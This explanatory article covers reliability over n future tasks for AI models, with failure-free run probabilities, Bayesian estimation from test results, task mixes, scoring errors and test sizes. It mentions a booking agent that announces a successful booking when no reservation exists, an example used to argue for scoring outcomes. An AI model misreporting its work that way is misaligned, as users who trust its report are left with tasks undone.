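# Reliability over the next n tasks: how confidence in a failure-free run falls with its length, and how to choose an AI model by it

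## What reliability over n future tasks means

Reliability over n future tasks is the probability that an AI model completes its next n tasks without a failure. The measure suits work in which one failure spoils the whole run. For example, a user who gives a model 100 invoices to pay, and who will check none of them, cares whether all 100 payments are correct. Even a model that succeeds on 99% of such tasks has only about a 37% chance of paying all 100 correctly.

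The measure comes from software reliability engineering, a field that uses test results and failure records to estimate how often a program will fail in use. In 2025 researchers applied it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### From hours of operation to numbers of tasks

Lyu's *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* (1996) gives the standard definition of reliability, which is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. The University of Washington's *Software reliability* lecture slide gives the example of a system with a reliability of 0.96 over one week when an expert uses it. Its reliability over two weeks would normally be lower, and its reliability over one week might be different for a novice.

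The period can be measured in units other than clock time. The *reliability* entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, also allows operating cycles or distance run, as long as whoever makes the claim states the unit. Musa's course notes, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, list "natural" units such as transactions, telephone calls and queries. A language model runs only when someone sends it a request, so the obvious unit is the task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) accordingly restates the definition as the probability that a model produces failure-free responses over a stated number of future tasks, for stated kinds of task and conditions of use.

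A task here is one self-contained unit of work that ends in success or failure, and it can take many prompts. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a customer-support assistant that has to resolve a billing dispute. The conversation may run over several turns, so the assessor has to decide beforehand where it ends and whether handing the customer over to a human counts as a success.

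A failure is a task whose result falls short of what the user required. Lyu separates failures from faults, which are the defects, or bugs, that cause them. A count of faults does not show how reliable software is, because some faults almost never cause a failure. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's example, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

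Traditional software usually has a specification, and a failure is a departure from it. Language models have no specification, so failure is defined by the chosen scoring rule. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat every reliability figure as conditional on a particular scoring rule, under which each output either passes or fails. Two assessors who disagree about what makes a good summary will get different figures for the same model, even if neither has made a mistake.

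The success probability, θ (theta), is the chance that the model succeeds on one task picked at random from its intended use. The operational profile describes that use by giving how often each kind of task occurs. So θ depends on both the model and its use. If a model drafts letters well but does arithmetic badly, its θ will be higher in an office that mostly sends letters than in one that mostly adds up columns of numbers.

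### The probability of a failure-free run

Write R(n) for the probability that all of the next n tasks succeed. Suppose that each task comes from the same operational profile, and that the outcome of one task leaves the chances on the next unchanged. Then the probability of two successes in a row is θ × θ, the probability of three is θ × θ × θ, and in general

R(n) = θ^n.

The reliability curve plots reliability over the next n tasks against n. Engineers use the same idea for machines that run over time. Electropedia calls reliability as a function of time, R(t), the reliability function or survival function.

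The multiplication is valid only if the tasks are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify this assumption for models that start every task in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier tasks. They exclude long workflows in which one task feeds into the next.

| θ | R(1) | R(10) | R(100) | R(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
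| 0.9999 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Nearly the same percentages recur along the diagonals of the table. When failures are rare, θ^n is close to e^(−n(1−θ)), where n(1−θ) is the average number of failures in a run of n tasks. About 90% of runs have no failures if that average is 0.1, and about 37% if it is 1. So a model that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks will fail at least once in nearly two thirds of 1,000-task runs.

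Users often have the question the other way round: they know how confident they need to be, and want to know how long a run they can risk. Call the required confidence c. The run must satisfy θ^n ≥ c. Taking logarithms gives n ln θ ≥ ln c, and dividing by ln θ, which is negative, reverses the inequality. The longest acceptable run is then

n = ln c / ln θ, rounded down.

For c = 0.9, this is 10 tasks at θ = 0.99, 105 at θ = 0.999 and 1,053 at θ = 0.9999. Raising c to 0.99 shortens the three runs to 1, 10 and 100 tasks. Solving for θ gives θ = c^(1/n), so a user who wants a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure needs a model that succeeds on about 99.9% of tasks.

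*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio for the steps within one long task, but rounds it up to find the first step at which the probability of success drops below the threshold. The paper's conclusion is optimistic because a seemingly marginal gain in accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, makes the acceptable run about ten times longer. The derivation assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step, but in the paper's experiments it fell as steps accumulated in a shared context. The formula is therefore better justified for separate tasks than for steps.

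How much reliability over n tasks matters depends on the consequences of a failure. If a user can quickly spot a bad result and ask again, the average success rate is most of what they need to know. Tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard need a success probability of 98% or more to be worth automating, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents (models that carry out work over many steps, usually with software tools). By the formula, a model with a 98% success rate has a 90% chance of completing 5 such tasks in a row and a 36% chance of completing 50.

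### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring procedure, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it got right. At best, the score estimates R(1), the reliability over a single task. Over 100 tasks, a model that scores 99% has a 37% chance of a failure-free run, compared with 90% for a model that scores 99.9%, but a reader who sees only the scores may think the two are nearly equal.

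A benchmark score usually differs from a user's θ because the benchmark's designers chose the tasks for their own purposes, so the user can't simply raise the score to the power n to get the reliability over n tasks. Zhao points out that many benchmarks collect difficult tasks to expose weaknesses, which makes them closer to the tests programmers use to find bugs than to a trial under normal conditions. A model's score on such a benchmark may be well below its θ in everyday use. Zhao still accepts that benchmark results can support a claim about reliability where the sampling matches the intended use, or where somebody can justify a link between the two.

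Even a perfectly representative benchmark has a finite number of tasks. A model with θ = 0.99 will pass a 100-task test without a failure 37% of the time, and a model with θ = 0.999 will do so 90% of the time. A perfect score therefore leaves both values quite possible, even though they give very different chances of completing the next 100 tasks without a failure.

### Chance and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty are at work here. Suppose somebody knew for certain that θ = 0.99. Of many runs of 100 tasks, about 37% would have no failure, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. Nothing that the user could learn about θ would reveal which kind of run comes next. That is chance. Ignorance is the other kind: nobody does know θ, and a finite test gives only an estimate of it. More testing reduces ignorance and leaves chance where it was. (Statisticians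 call the two aleatory and epistemic uncertainty.)

Both are present even in a program that behaves the same way every time. As Zhao explains, such a program fails whenever a user gives it an input that triggers a fault. The assessor does not know which inputs those are and cannot predict which inputs users will supply. A language model adds some randomness of its own, since the quality of its answer to the same prompt may vary from one attempt to the next.

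Suppose that a coin landing heads counts as a success. If the coin is known to be fair, θ is 0.5 and the probability of all three of the next tosses landing heads is 0.125. The uncertainty about the outcome then comes only from chance. If the coin's bias is unknown, there is also ignorance about θ, which Bayesian statistics represents by a probability distribution over its possible values. This distribution is called the prior before the test and the posterior once it has been updated with the results.

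Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues work through a case with ten tosses and three heads, or, in the notation for models, N = 10 test tasks of which r = 7 failed. Their prior is a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetrical hump between 0 and 1 that peaks at 0.5. In calculating the mean, it counts as two heads and two tails already seen. Adding the three heads and seven tails from the test gives a Beta(2 + 3, 2 + 7), or Beta(5, 9), posterior, whose mean is 5/14, or about 0.36. That lies between the test's 0.30 and the prior's mean of 0.50.

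The posterior is still wide, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. With 1,000 tosses and 300 heads, the same prior would give a posterior mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.014. Little uncertainty about the coin's bias would remain, but the next toss would still be uncertain, with a 30% chance of heads.

With real models, uncertainty about θ can outweigh everything else in R(n). In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read a saved page from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard codes for a substance. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. When the researchers computed posteriors from a set of priors, R(10) ranged from 0.69 to 0.995 depending on the prior, whereas taking the 90 successes at face value would put θ at 1 and predict a failure-free run of any length.

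Even this range is probably too narrow, because the 90 runs covered only nine substances, ten times each. When the researchers counted each substance once, as nine successes in nine trials, the estimated failure probability ranged from 0.4% to 34%, which puts R(10) between 0.02 and 0.96.

### Many tasks and long tasks

The n in R(n) counts tasks, whatever their length. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines one task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems therefore counts as 1,000 one-hour tasks, since 1,000 people could each take one. Debugging a complex system can be a single task of many hours if each fix brings up a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier fixes.

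Longer tasks tend to be harder, which lowers θ, while more tasks raise the exponent. METR measures the effect of length with the time horizon, the task length (in a human expert's working time) at which it predicts an agent will succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Both probabilities are low for anyone who needs a run without failures, because ten independent tasks all succeed about 11% of the time at θ = 0.8 and about 0.1% of the time at θ = 0.5.

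METR's data also show that θ can average over tasks with very different success rates. A GPT-5 agent had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If ten new tasks are picked at random from that range, the chance that the agent succeeds on all ten is still θ^10, with θ at roughly one half, because each pick may be a task it cannot do. If one task is picked at random and attempted ten times, the chance that every attempt succeeds is at least about a third, because the agent always succeeds on that share of the tasks. R(n) describes the first case, where each task is a new one.

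METR does not report a horizon at 99%. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Yet at θ = 0.99, a user can be 90% confident of a failure-free run of only ten tasks.

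## Defining the tasks and collecting the test results

An estimate of R(n) starts from the number of test tasks, N, and the number that failed, r. Before running the test, the assessor should decide what counts as one task, what counts as a failure, who or what will score it, and how often each kind of task comes up in use. These decisions can change the estimate more than the choice of statistical method does, and an assessor who makes them after seeing the results may choose definitions that make the model look better.

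### One task, from a fresh start

An agent that books flights may announce a successful booking when no reservation exists. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome in its engineering guidance. The transcript is the record of everything the agent wrote and did, and the outcome is the final state of its environment. A traveller who won't check the booking needs a score based on the outcome.

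The results also depend on whether the assessor scores steps or whole bookings. If the agent gets 99% of its steps right and a booking takes ten independent steps, it completes only about 90% of bookings. An assessor who scores steps but treats n as a number of bookings will make the agent look much more reliable than it is.

Each test task should begin in a fresh session to keep the tasks independent. A model that can see its earlier answers may repeat a mistake or learn from an example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore sent every test question as a separate request with no conversation history. A test run this way does not cover working through 100 tasks in one long chat.

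Other test conditions should also match the intended use. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark for agents, with different amounts of computing resources, and the score differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least resources. Internet access also matters, because a model may find the answers to a published benchmark online. The news site Executive Gov reports that a 2026 draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, treats the decision to allow it as particularly consequential.

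### The mix of tasks

If a model meets several kinds of task, its θ is the average of its success probabilities on each kind, weighted by how often each occurs:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

The weights are the operational profile, and they can matter more than the choice of model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. GPT-4o scored 0.909 on BoolQ and 0.552 on RACE-H, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.900 and 0.840. The researchers then varied the share of RACE-H questions. The table treats the scores as true success rates and adds the probability of five successes in a row.

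| Share of RACE-H | GPT-4o, θ | GPT-4o, R(5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, θ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, R(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 51.7% | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

The two models are close when the work includes few RACE-H questions, but when it includes many, GPT-4o is only about one-sixth as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete five tasks without a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's θ falls only slightly, but that is enough to lower its R(5) from 0.57 to 0.43. GPT-4o is the better choice only if RACE-H questions make up less than about 3% of the work. Newer models have superseded both, so the scores are useful only to illustrate the effect.

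GPT-4o's score of 0.552 on the RACE-H questions is odd, because GPT-4o-mini, its smaller and cheaper version, scored 0.820 on the same questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the low score as a real weakness, but a problem with the prompt or with the scoring of GPT-4o's answers could produce the same gap. The calculation for the mix is the same in either case.

The middle row weights the two datasets by size, and there is no reason why a user's work should match those weights. Better weights come from logs of real use or, before a launch, from the judgement of people who know the work. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true mix and the true θ, 0.586. With 1,900 test tasks and a simple Bayesian model, weights based on dataset size gave an error of 0.013, against 0.008 for the true weights. With 19,000 tasks, the weights based on dataset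 size gave the smaller error, 0.005 against 0.007. The wrong weights did little harm here because they happened to give nearly the same average as the true ones, but the GPT-4o example shows that this doesn't always happen.

An assessor who is unsure of the mix can compute the curve for several plausible mixes. θ also has a lower bound, because a weighted average cannot fall below its lowest component. If we take the scores at face value, θ is at least 0.552 for GPT-4o and 0.840 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whatever the mix of these two kinds of question.

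### What counts as a success

A model's measured success rate can depend on how many attempts it gets at each task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 257 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with automatic tests. Its success rate was 0.471 when only the first attempt counted and 0.494 when one success in three attempts was enough, a difference of about six tasks. The paper's main table gives the same model a single-attempt rate of 0.450 on MBPP, so the paper's two single-attempt figures differ by nearly as much.

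If every attempt at every task had an independent 0.471 chance of success, the best of three would succeed about 85% of the time. The actual gain from retrying was small, even though the automatic tests could pick out a good attempt, so almost all of the tasks that failed once must have failed three times. Without such tests, a user can't know which of the three answers to keep, so the single-attempt figure is the relevant one.

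Many results are not clearly right or wrong. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) sort answers into categories such as correct, partly correct, refusal and formatting error, and give each category a weight. The weighted average is fine for ranking models, but it can't be raised to the power n to get R(n). A model that earned half marks on every task would average 0.5 without completing any of them. To compute R(n), the assessor has to decide which categories count as success. That depends on the user, since a refusal may be harmless if a colleague picks up the task but a failure if the work runs overnight unattended.

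### How scoring errors limit what a test can show

For code the scorer is usually a set of automatic tests, for maths a comparison with a known answer, and for legal analysis an expert's judgement. All of them make mistakes. Let a be the chance that the scorer rejects a correct result, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In the long run, the test records a success rate of

q = θ(1 − a) + (1 − θ)b.

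A perfect model has θ = 1 and scores 1 − a. If the scorer rejects 1% of correct results, the perfect model scores 99%, and anyone who treats that score as its true success rate will estimate that it has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

In principle the assessor can correct for this by solving the equation for θ, which gives θ = (q − b)/(1 − a − b). But the correction needs very exact values of a and b, and few assessors know their scorer's error rate to within half a percentage point. Suppose that b is zero and the model scores 98.5%. If a is 0.5%, θ is about 0.990 and R(100) is 36%. If a is 1%, θ is about 0.995 and R(100) is 60%. If a is 1.5%, θ is 1 and R(100) is 100%.

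Checking every recorded failure by hand is a better remedy for wrong rejections, and it takes little work when failures are few. Wrong acceptances are harder to find because they are mixed in with many real successes. Suppose somebody rechecks 300 recorded successes, picked at random, and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all recorded successes were really failures, a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. So the check supports a θ of no more than about 99%, at 95% confidence. To support 99.9%, it would have to cover about 3,000 recorded successes.

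*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) raises a related worry that real failures may go unnoticed among the bad labels in older benchmarks, on which models already score around 95%. Researchers commonly attribute the remaining errors to wrong labels and ambiguous questions, so they stop using these benchmarks.

### Error bars and related tasks

Even with perfect scoring, a test covers only a sample of the tasks that a user might bring. For years most published scores took no account of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that developers should treat test questions as a random draw from a much larger population and report how far the score might be from the model's average over that population. If a share s of N independent tasks succeeded, the standard error is

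SE = √(s(1 − s)/N),

and a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below s to 1.96 above. A model that succeeds on 95% of 400 tasks has an interval from about 92.9% to 97.1%. That may look narrow, but over 20 future tasks it corresponds to anything from a 23% to a 56% chance of a failure-free run.

The formula fails when questions come in groups. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which add a term for each pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the model scores above its average on both questions or below it on both. This adjustment made the standard error 3.05 times larger on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.10 times larger on RACE-H. Precision grows only with the square root of N, so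 the 9,622 DROP questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones.

Repeated attempts at the same question help less than new questions, because they average out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck of which questions are in the test. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, unlimited attempts remove only two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.

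Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that Miller's basic interval is unreliable for small tests. They simulated thousands of tests with known success probabilities. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. If every answer is correct, s(1 − s) is zero, so the error bar has zero width however short the test. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the older Wilson interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

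Clustering also matters when planning a test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used maths problems that researchers had generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. When they came from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

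The penalty depends on how alike the tasks from one source are. Qiu found much less similarity within a project in SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from 12 software projects. There, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 picked at random from the whole set. Somebody who tests a model on 100 invoices can't know beforehand how alike each supplier's invoices will be, so one invoice from each of 100 suppliers is a safer choice than ten from each of ten.

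### Why high reliability is expensive to measure

Most of the information about a very reliable model comes from its failures, which are rare. If the failure probability p = 1 − θ is small, the standard error of its estimate is about √(p/N), so reaching a standard error of e takes about p/e² tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with "five nines", meaning it succeeds 99.999% of the time. Measuring its failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 10 million tasks. The same relative precision takes 100,000 tasks for a model at 99.9% and 10,000 for one at 99%. In all three cases, the test needs to produce about 100 failures.

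Kim and colleagues looked for a faster way to find failures. They took nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each problem they took a majority vote over 4 to 24 attempts and counted a wrong majority or a tie as a failure.

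The failures were systematic. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on it occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio had a 1 for the water. The model would add an unnecessary conversion from cups to teaspoons. On a third template, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when one value was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

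This pattern lets a test sample more heavily where failures are common and then correct for the uneven sampling. The procedure first draws every name and number with equal probability. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failed problems. After ten rounds, the final estimate weights each failure by the problem's original probability divided by its new one, so a failure on a problem now drawn ten times as often counts as a tenth of a failure. A test made up of hard problems would normally understate θ, and the weights remove that bias. Part of the sample still comes from the original distribution, so every problem can be drawn.

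For Gemini on one template, with a vote over 16 attempts, the method needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. On the same template, the saving was less than threefold with 8 attempts and almost nothing with 4. For the other combinations of model and template, savings ranged from none to about 17-fold.

The saving depends on failures being concentrated. Voting helps because it filters out occasional slips and leaves the mistakes a model makes nearly every time. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well for a single attempt, which is how most people use a model. The method also needs tasks that a program can generate and score in large numbers, which might include invoices but would not include legal advice. Most of the precise estimates were for failure rates between roughly 0.01% and 0.1%, or three to four nines. Where a model never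 failed, the researchers could only put an upper limit of 0.00053% on its failure rate.

The measurements still separate models that an ordinary benchmark would rank as equal. On a template about the length of a fish, with votes over 16 attempts, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. All three succeed more than 99.9% of the time, but their chances of a failure-free run over 1,000 such problems are about 78%, 72% and 54%. These figures assume every version of the problem is equally likely, so the chance would be much lower for a user whose work often involves the values a model gets wrong.

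## Computing the curve from test results

A test gives the assessor N and r but not θ, so there is no single value to put into θ^n. The Bayesian solution is to average θ^n over all possible values of θ, giving more weight to values that fit the test results better. This average is called the predictive reliability.

Suppose, for simplicity, that θ can only be 0.99 or 0.999, and that both seem equally likely before testing. The model then completes 100 test tasks without a failure. This would happen 36.6% of the time if θ were 0.99 and 90.5% of the time if it were 0.999. The probability that θ is 0.99 therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.366/(0.366 + 0.905), or 0.29, and the probability that it is 0.999 rises to 0.71. The chance of completing the next 100 tasks without a failure is 0.29 × 0.366 + 0.71 × 0.905, or about 75%.

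*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a handbook for suppliers to the European Space Agency, recommends longer lists of this kind as a simple way to approximate any prior. The list can include θ = 1 if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults. Littlewood and Strigini consider that belief reasonable for some simple programs but implausible for complex ones.

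### From a Beta prior to the curve

In practice θ could be anything between 0 and 1, so a continuous distribution replaces the list. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) prior, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). If θ is the true value, the probability of any particular sequence of N − r successes and r failures is θ^(N−r) × (1−θ)^r. Multiplying the two gives

θ^(a+N−r−1) × (1−θ)^(b+r−1),

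which has the same form as the prior. The posterior is therefore Beta(a + N − r, b + r). As in the coin example, the test's successes are added to a and its failures to b.

The next step is to average θ^n over this posterior. The extra factor θ^n raises the exponent of θ by n and changes nothing else. The area under the curve θ^(x−1) × (1−θ)^(y−1) between 0 and 1 is a standard quantity, the Beta function B(x, y), so the average is a ratio of two such areas:

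R(n) = B(a + N − r + n, b + r) / B(a + N − r, b + r).

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call this the "textbook" model and use it as a baseline for language models with one kind of task. The Beta functions themselves are often too small for a computer to store, but their logarithms are not. In a spreadsheet, the formula is

EXP(GAMMALN(a+N−r+n) + GAMMALN(a+b+N) − GAMMALN(a+N−r) − GAMMALN(a+b+N+n)).

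The assessor still has to choose a and b. For an assessor with no earlier information, Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, set both to 1, which gives the uniform prior and treats all values of θ as equally likely. They would prefer a prior that reflects real knowledge of the system, but acknowledge that people find it hard to express such knowledge as a distribution.

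### When the test has no failures

With a uniform prior and r = 0, the formula becomes very simple. After N successes in N tests, the chance that the next task succeeds is (N+1)/(N+2). If it does succeed, there are now N + 1 successes, and the chance for the task after that is (N+2)/(N+3). Multiplying n of these fractions together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator:

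R(n) = (N + 1) / (N + 1 + n).

A run as long as the test therefore has about an even chance of being failure-free. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same rule for software that runs continuously. After a period without failures, such software has a 50:50 chance of running for at least as long again before it next fails.

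To find how many clean tests a required confidence c demands, solve for N:

N = n × c/(1 − c) − 1.

A user needs about 9n clean tests to be 90% confident that the next n tasks will all succeed, 19n to be 95% confident and 99n to be 99% confident. The user with 100 invoices to pay needs 899 clean tests to be 90% confident that the model will pay them all correctly, and 9,899 to be 99% confident.

A model can easily be good enough for the job and still fail this test. At θ = 0.999, the true chance of paying 100 invoices correctly is 90.5%, which meets the 90% requirement, but the chance of getting through 899 tests without a failure is only 41%. At θ = 0.9999, the chance of passing all 899 rises to 91%. An assessor who insists on a test with no failures will usually need a model much better than the job requires.

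These rules depend on the uniform prior, especially its b. With no failures in a long test, R(n) is roughly (N/(N + n))^b, so b acts like a count of earlier failures. For a run as long as the test, R(n) is about 50% with b = 1, 71% with b = 0.5 and 25% with b = 2. For the GPT-5-mini agent with 90 clean runs, a uniform prior gives an R(10) of 91/101, or 0.90, which is one point in the wide range that its testers found. An assessor who can't defend a full prior may prefer the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), which finds the lowest R(n) that a few stated beliefs allow.

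### One test, several claims

Littlewood and Wright's main example came from a nuclear power station, where software had to shut the reactor down in an emergency. The probability of failure each time the system was called on had to be no more than 1 in 1,000. The utility company, which had a simulator that could generate realistic emergencies, offered to show the regulator statistically that the system met this requirement. With a uniform prior, 4,602 emergencies handled without a failure give 99% confidence that θ is above 0.999. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 4,603.

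Neither version answers the practical question of whether the system will work every time over the next year or the next ten years. The predictive formula does, once somebody has estimated how many emergencies to expect. After 4,602 clean tests it gives:

| Future tasks, n | Calculation | R(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 4,603/4,649 | 99.0% |
| 500 | 4,603/5,103 | 90.2% |
| 1,000 | 4,603/5,603 | 82.2% |

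The handbook for the European Space Agency compares these three lengths to customers who plan to keep the software for different periods. All three customers have the same evidence, but the one who plans to use the software longest gets the least assurance. A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as 99% or 82% reliable, so a buyer needs to know how many tasks the percentage covers.

### When the test has some failures

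Most language models fail at least once in a long test. If model A fails 10 of 1,000 test tasks, a uniform prior gives a Beta(991, 11) posterior for its success rate. The posterior mean is 991/1,002, or about 0.989, slightly below the observed success rate of 0.99 because the prior in effect adds one success and one failure.

The table compares the predictive reliability with two shortcuts. One raises the observed success rate to the power n, and the other does the same with the posterior mean.

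| n | 0.99^n | Posterior mean to the power n | Predictive R(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.332 | 0.349 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.055 |

For 10 tasks, the choice between the predictive figure and 0.99^n hardly matters. The predictive figure is a little lower at 100 tasks, equal at about 200, and higher at 300. At 1,000 tasks it is about eleven times as high (0.05% compared with 0.004%).

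The prior lowers the estimate of θ, which lowers the whole curve, but averaging over θ raises it, and does so more for longer runs. When n is above 1, the graph of θ^n bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of θ^n is higher than the value of θ^n at the average θ.

Suppose that θ is equally likely to be 0.985 or 0.995, so its average is 0.99. The chance of a failure-free run over 300 tasks is 1.1% at the lower value and 22.2% at the higher one. These average 11.7%, more than twice the 4.9% obtained by using 0.99 for θ. The average is larger because the higher value raises the chance far more than the lower value reduces it, as a chance of 4.9% can fall by at most 4.9 percentage points.

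The same effect appears one task at a time. Before the run starts, model A's chance of succeeding on the first task is 991/1,002, or 98.9%. If it completes 300 tasks without a failure, its chance on the next one is 1,291/1,302, or 99.2%. The estimate rises because a long run of successes is evidence that θ was towards the upper end of the plausible range all along, not because the model has improved. This is why the far end of the predictive curve falls more slowly than any curve with a fixed θ, and why a less thoroughly tested model can appear to overtake model A on long runs.

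Using an average success probability can give too high or too low an estimate, depending on what the user wants to know. *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, is a concave function of the success probability. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of how language models reason under limits on answer length, points out that using the average can therefore overstate pass@k when some questions are harder than others. For a run in which every task must succeed, using the average of an uncertain θ understates the chance of success.

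Even so, with ten failures in 1,000 tests, model A's record supports a failure-free run of only 9 tasks at 90% confidence. If all the tests had succeeded, it would support a run of 111.

### A lower bound for the curve

A predictive reliability of 0.35 could come from a model whose true R(100) is almost certainly close to 0.35, or from one about which very little is known. A lower bound helps tell these cases apart. Since θ^n rises with θ, the assessor can get this bound by finding the value that θ exceeds with 95% posterior probability and raising it to the power n.

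For model A that value is about 0.983, which a spreadsheet gives as BETA.INV(0.05, 991, 11). The lower bounds on R(n) are 0.84 for 10 tasks, 0.18 for 100 and 0.006 for 300, compared with predictive values of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.055. The relative gap grows with the length of the run because raising θ to a higher power magnifies small differences in θ.

After a clean test with a uniform prior, the 95% lower bound has a formula of its own:

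0.05^(n/(N+1)).

For the reactor system's 4,602 clean tests, the bound is 97.1% for 46 tasks, 72.2% for 500 and 52.2% for 1,000. For a run of N + 1 tasks, one more than the number tested, the bound is 5%, although the predictive reliability is 50%. The posterior for R(n) is then flat, meaning that the true chance of a failure-free run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The 50% therefore reflects almost total ignorance about the model, but a user could easily mistake it for knowledge that half of such runs succeed.

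Which figure to report depends on how often the user will repeat the run. A user who will make only one run of 100 tasks should use the predictive reliability as the chance that it succeeds, because it already allows for the uncertainty about θ. The lower bound matters more to a company that will make many such runs with the same model. Suppose it plans 50 runs of 100 tasks with model A. Based on the predictive reliability, it should expect about 17 failure-free runs. But all 50 runs share the same unknown θ, so if θ is worse than expected, every run is less likely to succeed. There is a 5% chance that the true R(100) is below 0.18, in which case the company should expect at most about nine failure-free runs. It should look at both figures before committing to the runs.

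Littlewood and Wright warn against the common mistake of treating a bound on θ as its true value. If a test has shown with 99% confidence that θ is above 0.999, there is still a 1% chance that it lies anywhere below. In the worst case, θ would be 0 with that 1% probability and 0.999 otherwise, so the chance of failure on the next task would be about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% that people assume. Using the full posterior avoids this problem. With the uniform prior and 4,602 clean tests, the chance of failure on the next task is 1 in 4,604, because very low values of θ have almost no weight. A bound is therefore safe to report beside the predictive figure, but not in place of it.

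### When a failure leads to a fix

So far the model has stayed the same throughout the test. In practice, people who see a failure often try to prevent the next one, perhaps by rewording the instructions or adding an automatic check. Does the test then have to start again from zero?

In the reactor case, the proposal was that any failure would stop the test, the engineers would remove the fault, and the repaired system would have to pass the original test from the beginning. People saw this as cautious because the system got no credit for its successes before the failure. Littlewood and Wright objected that it also discards the failure, which is evidence against the system and perhaps against the team that built it.

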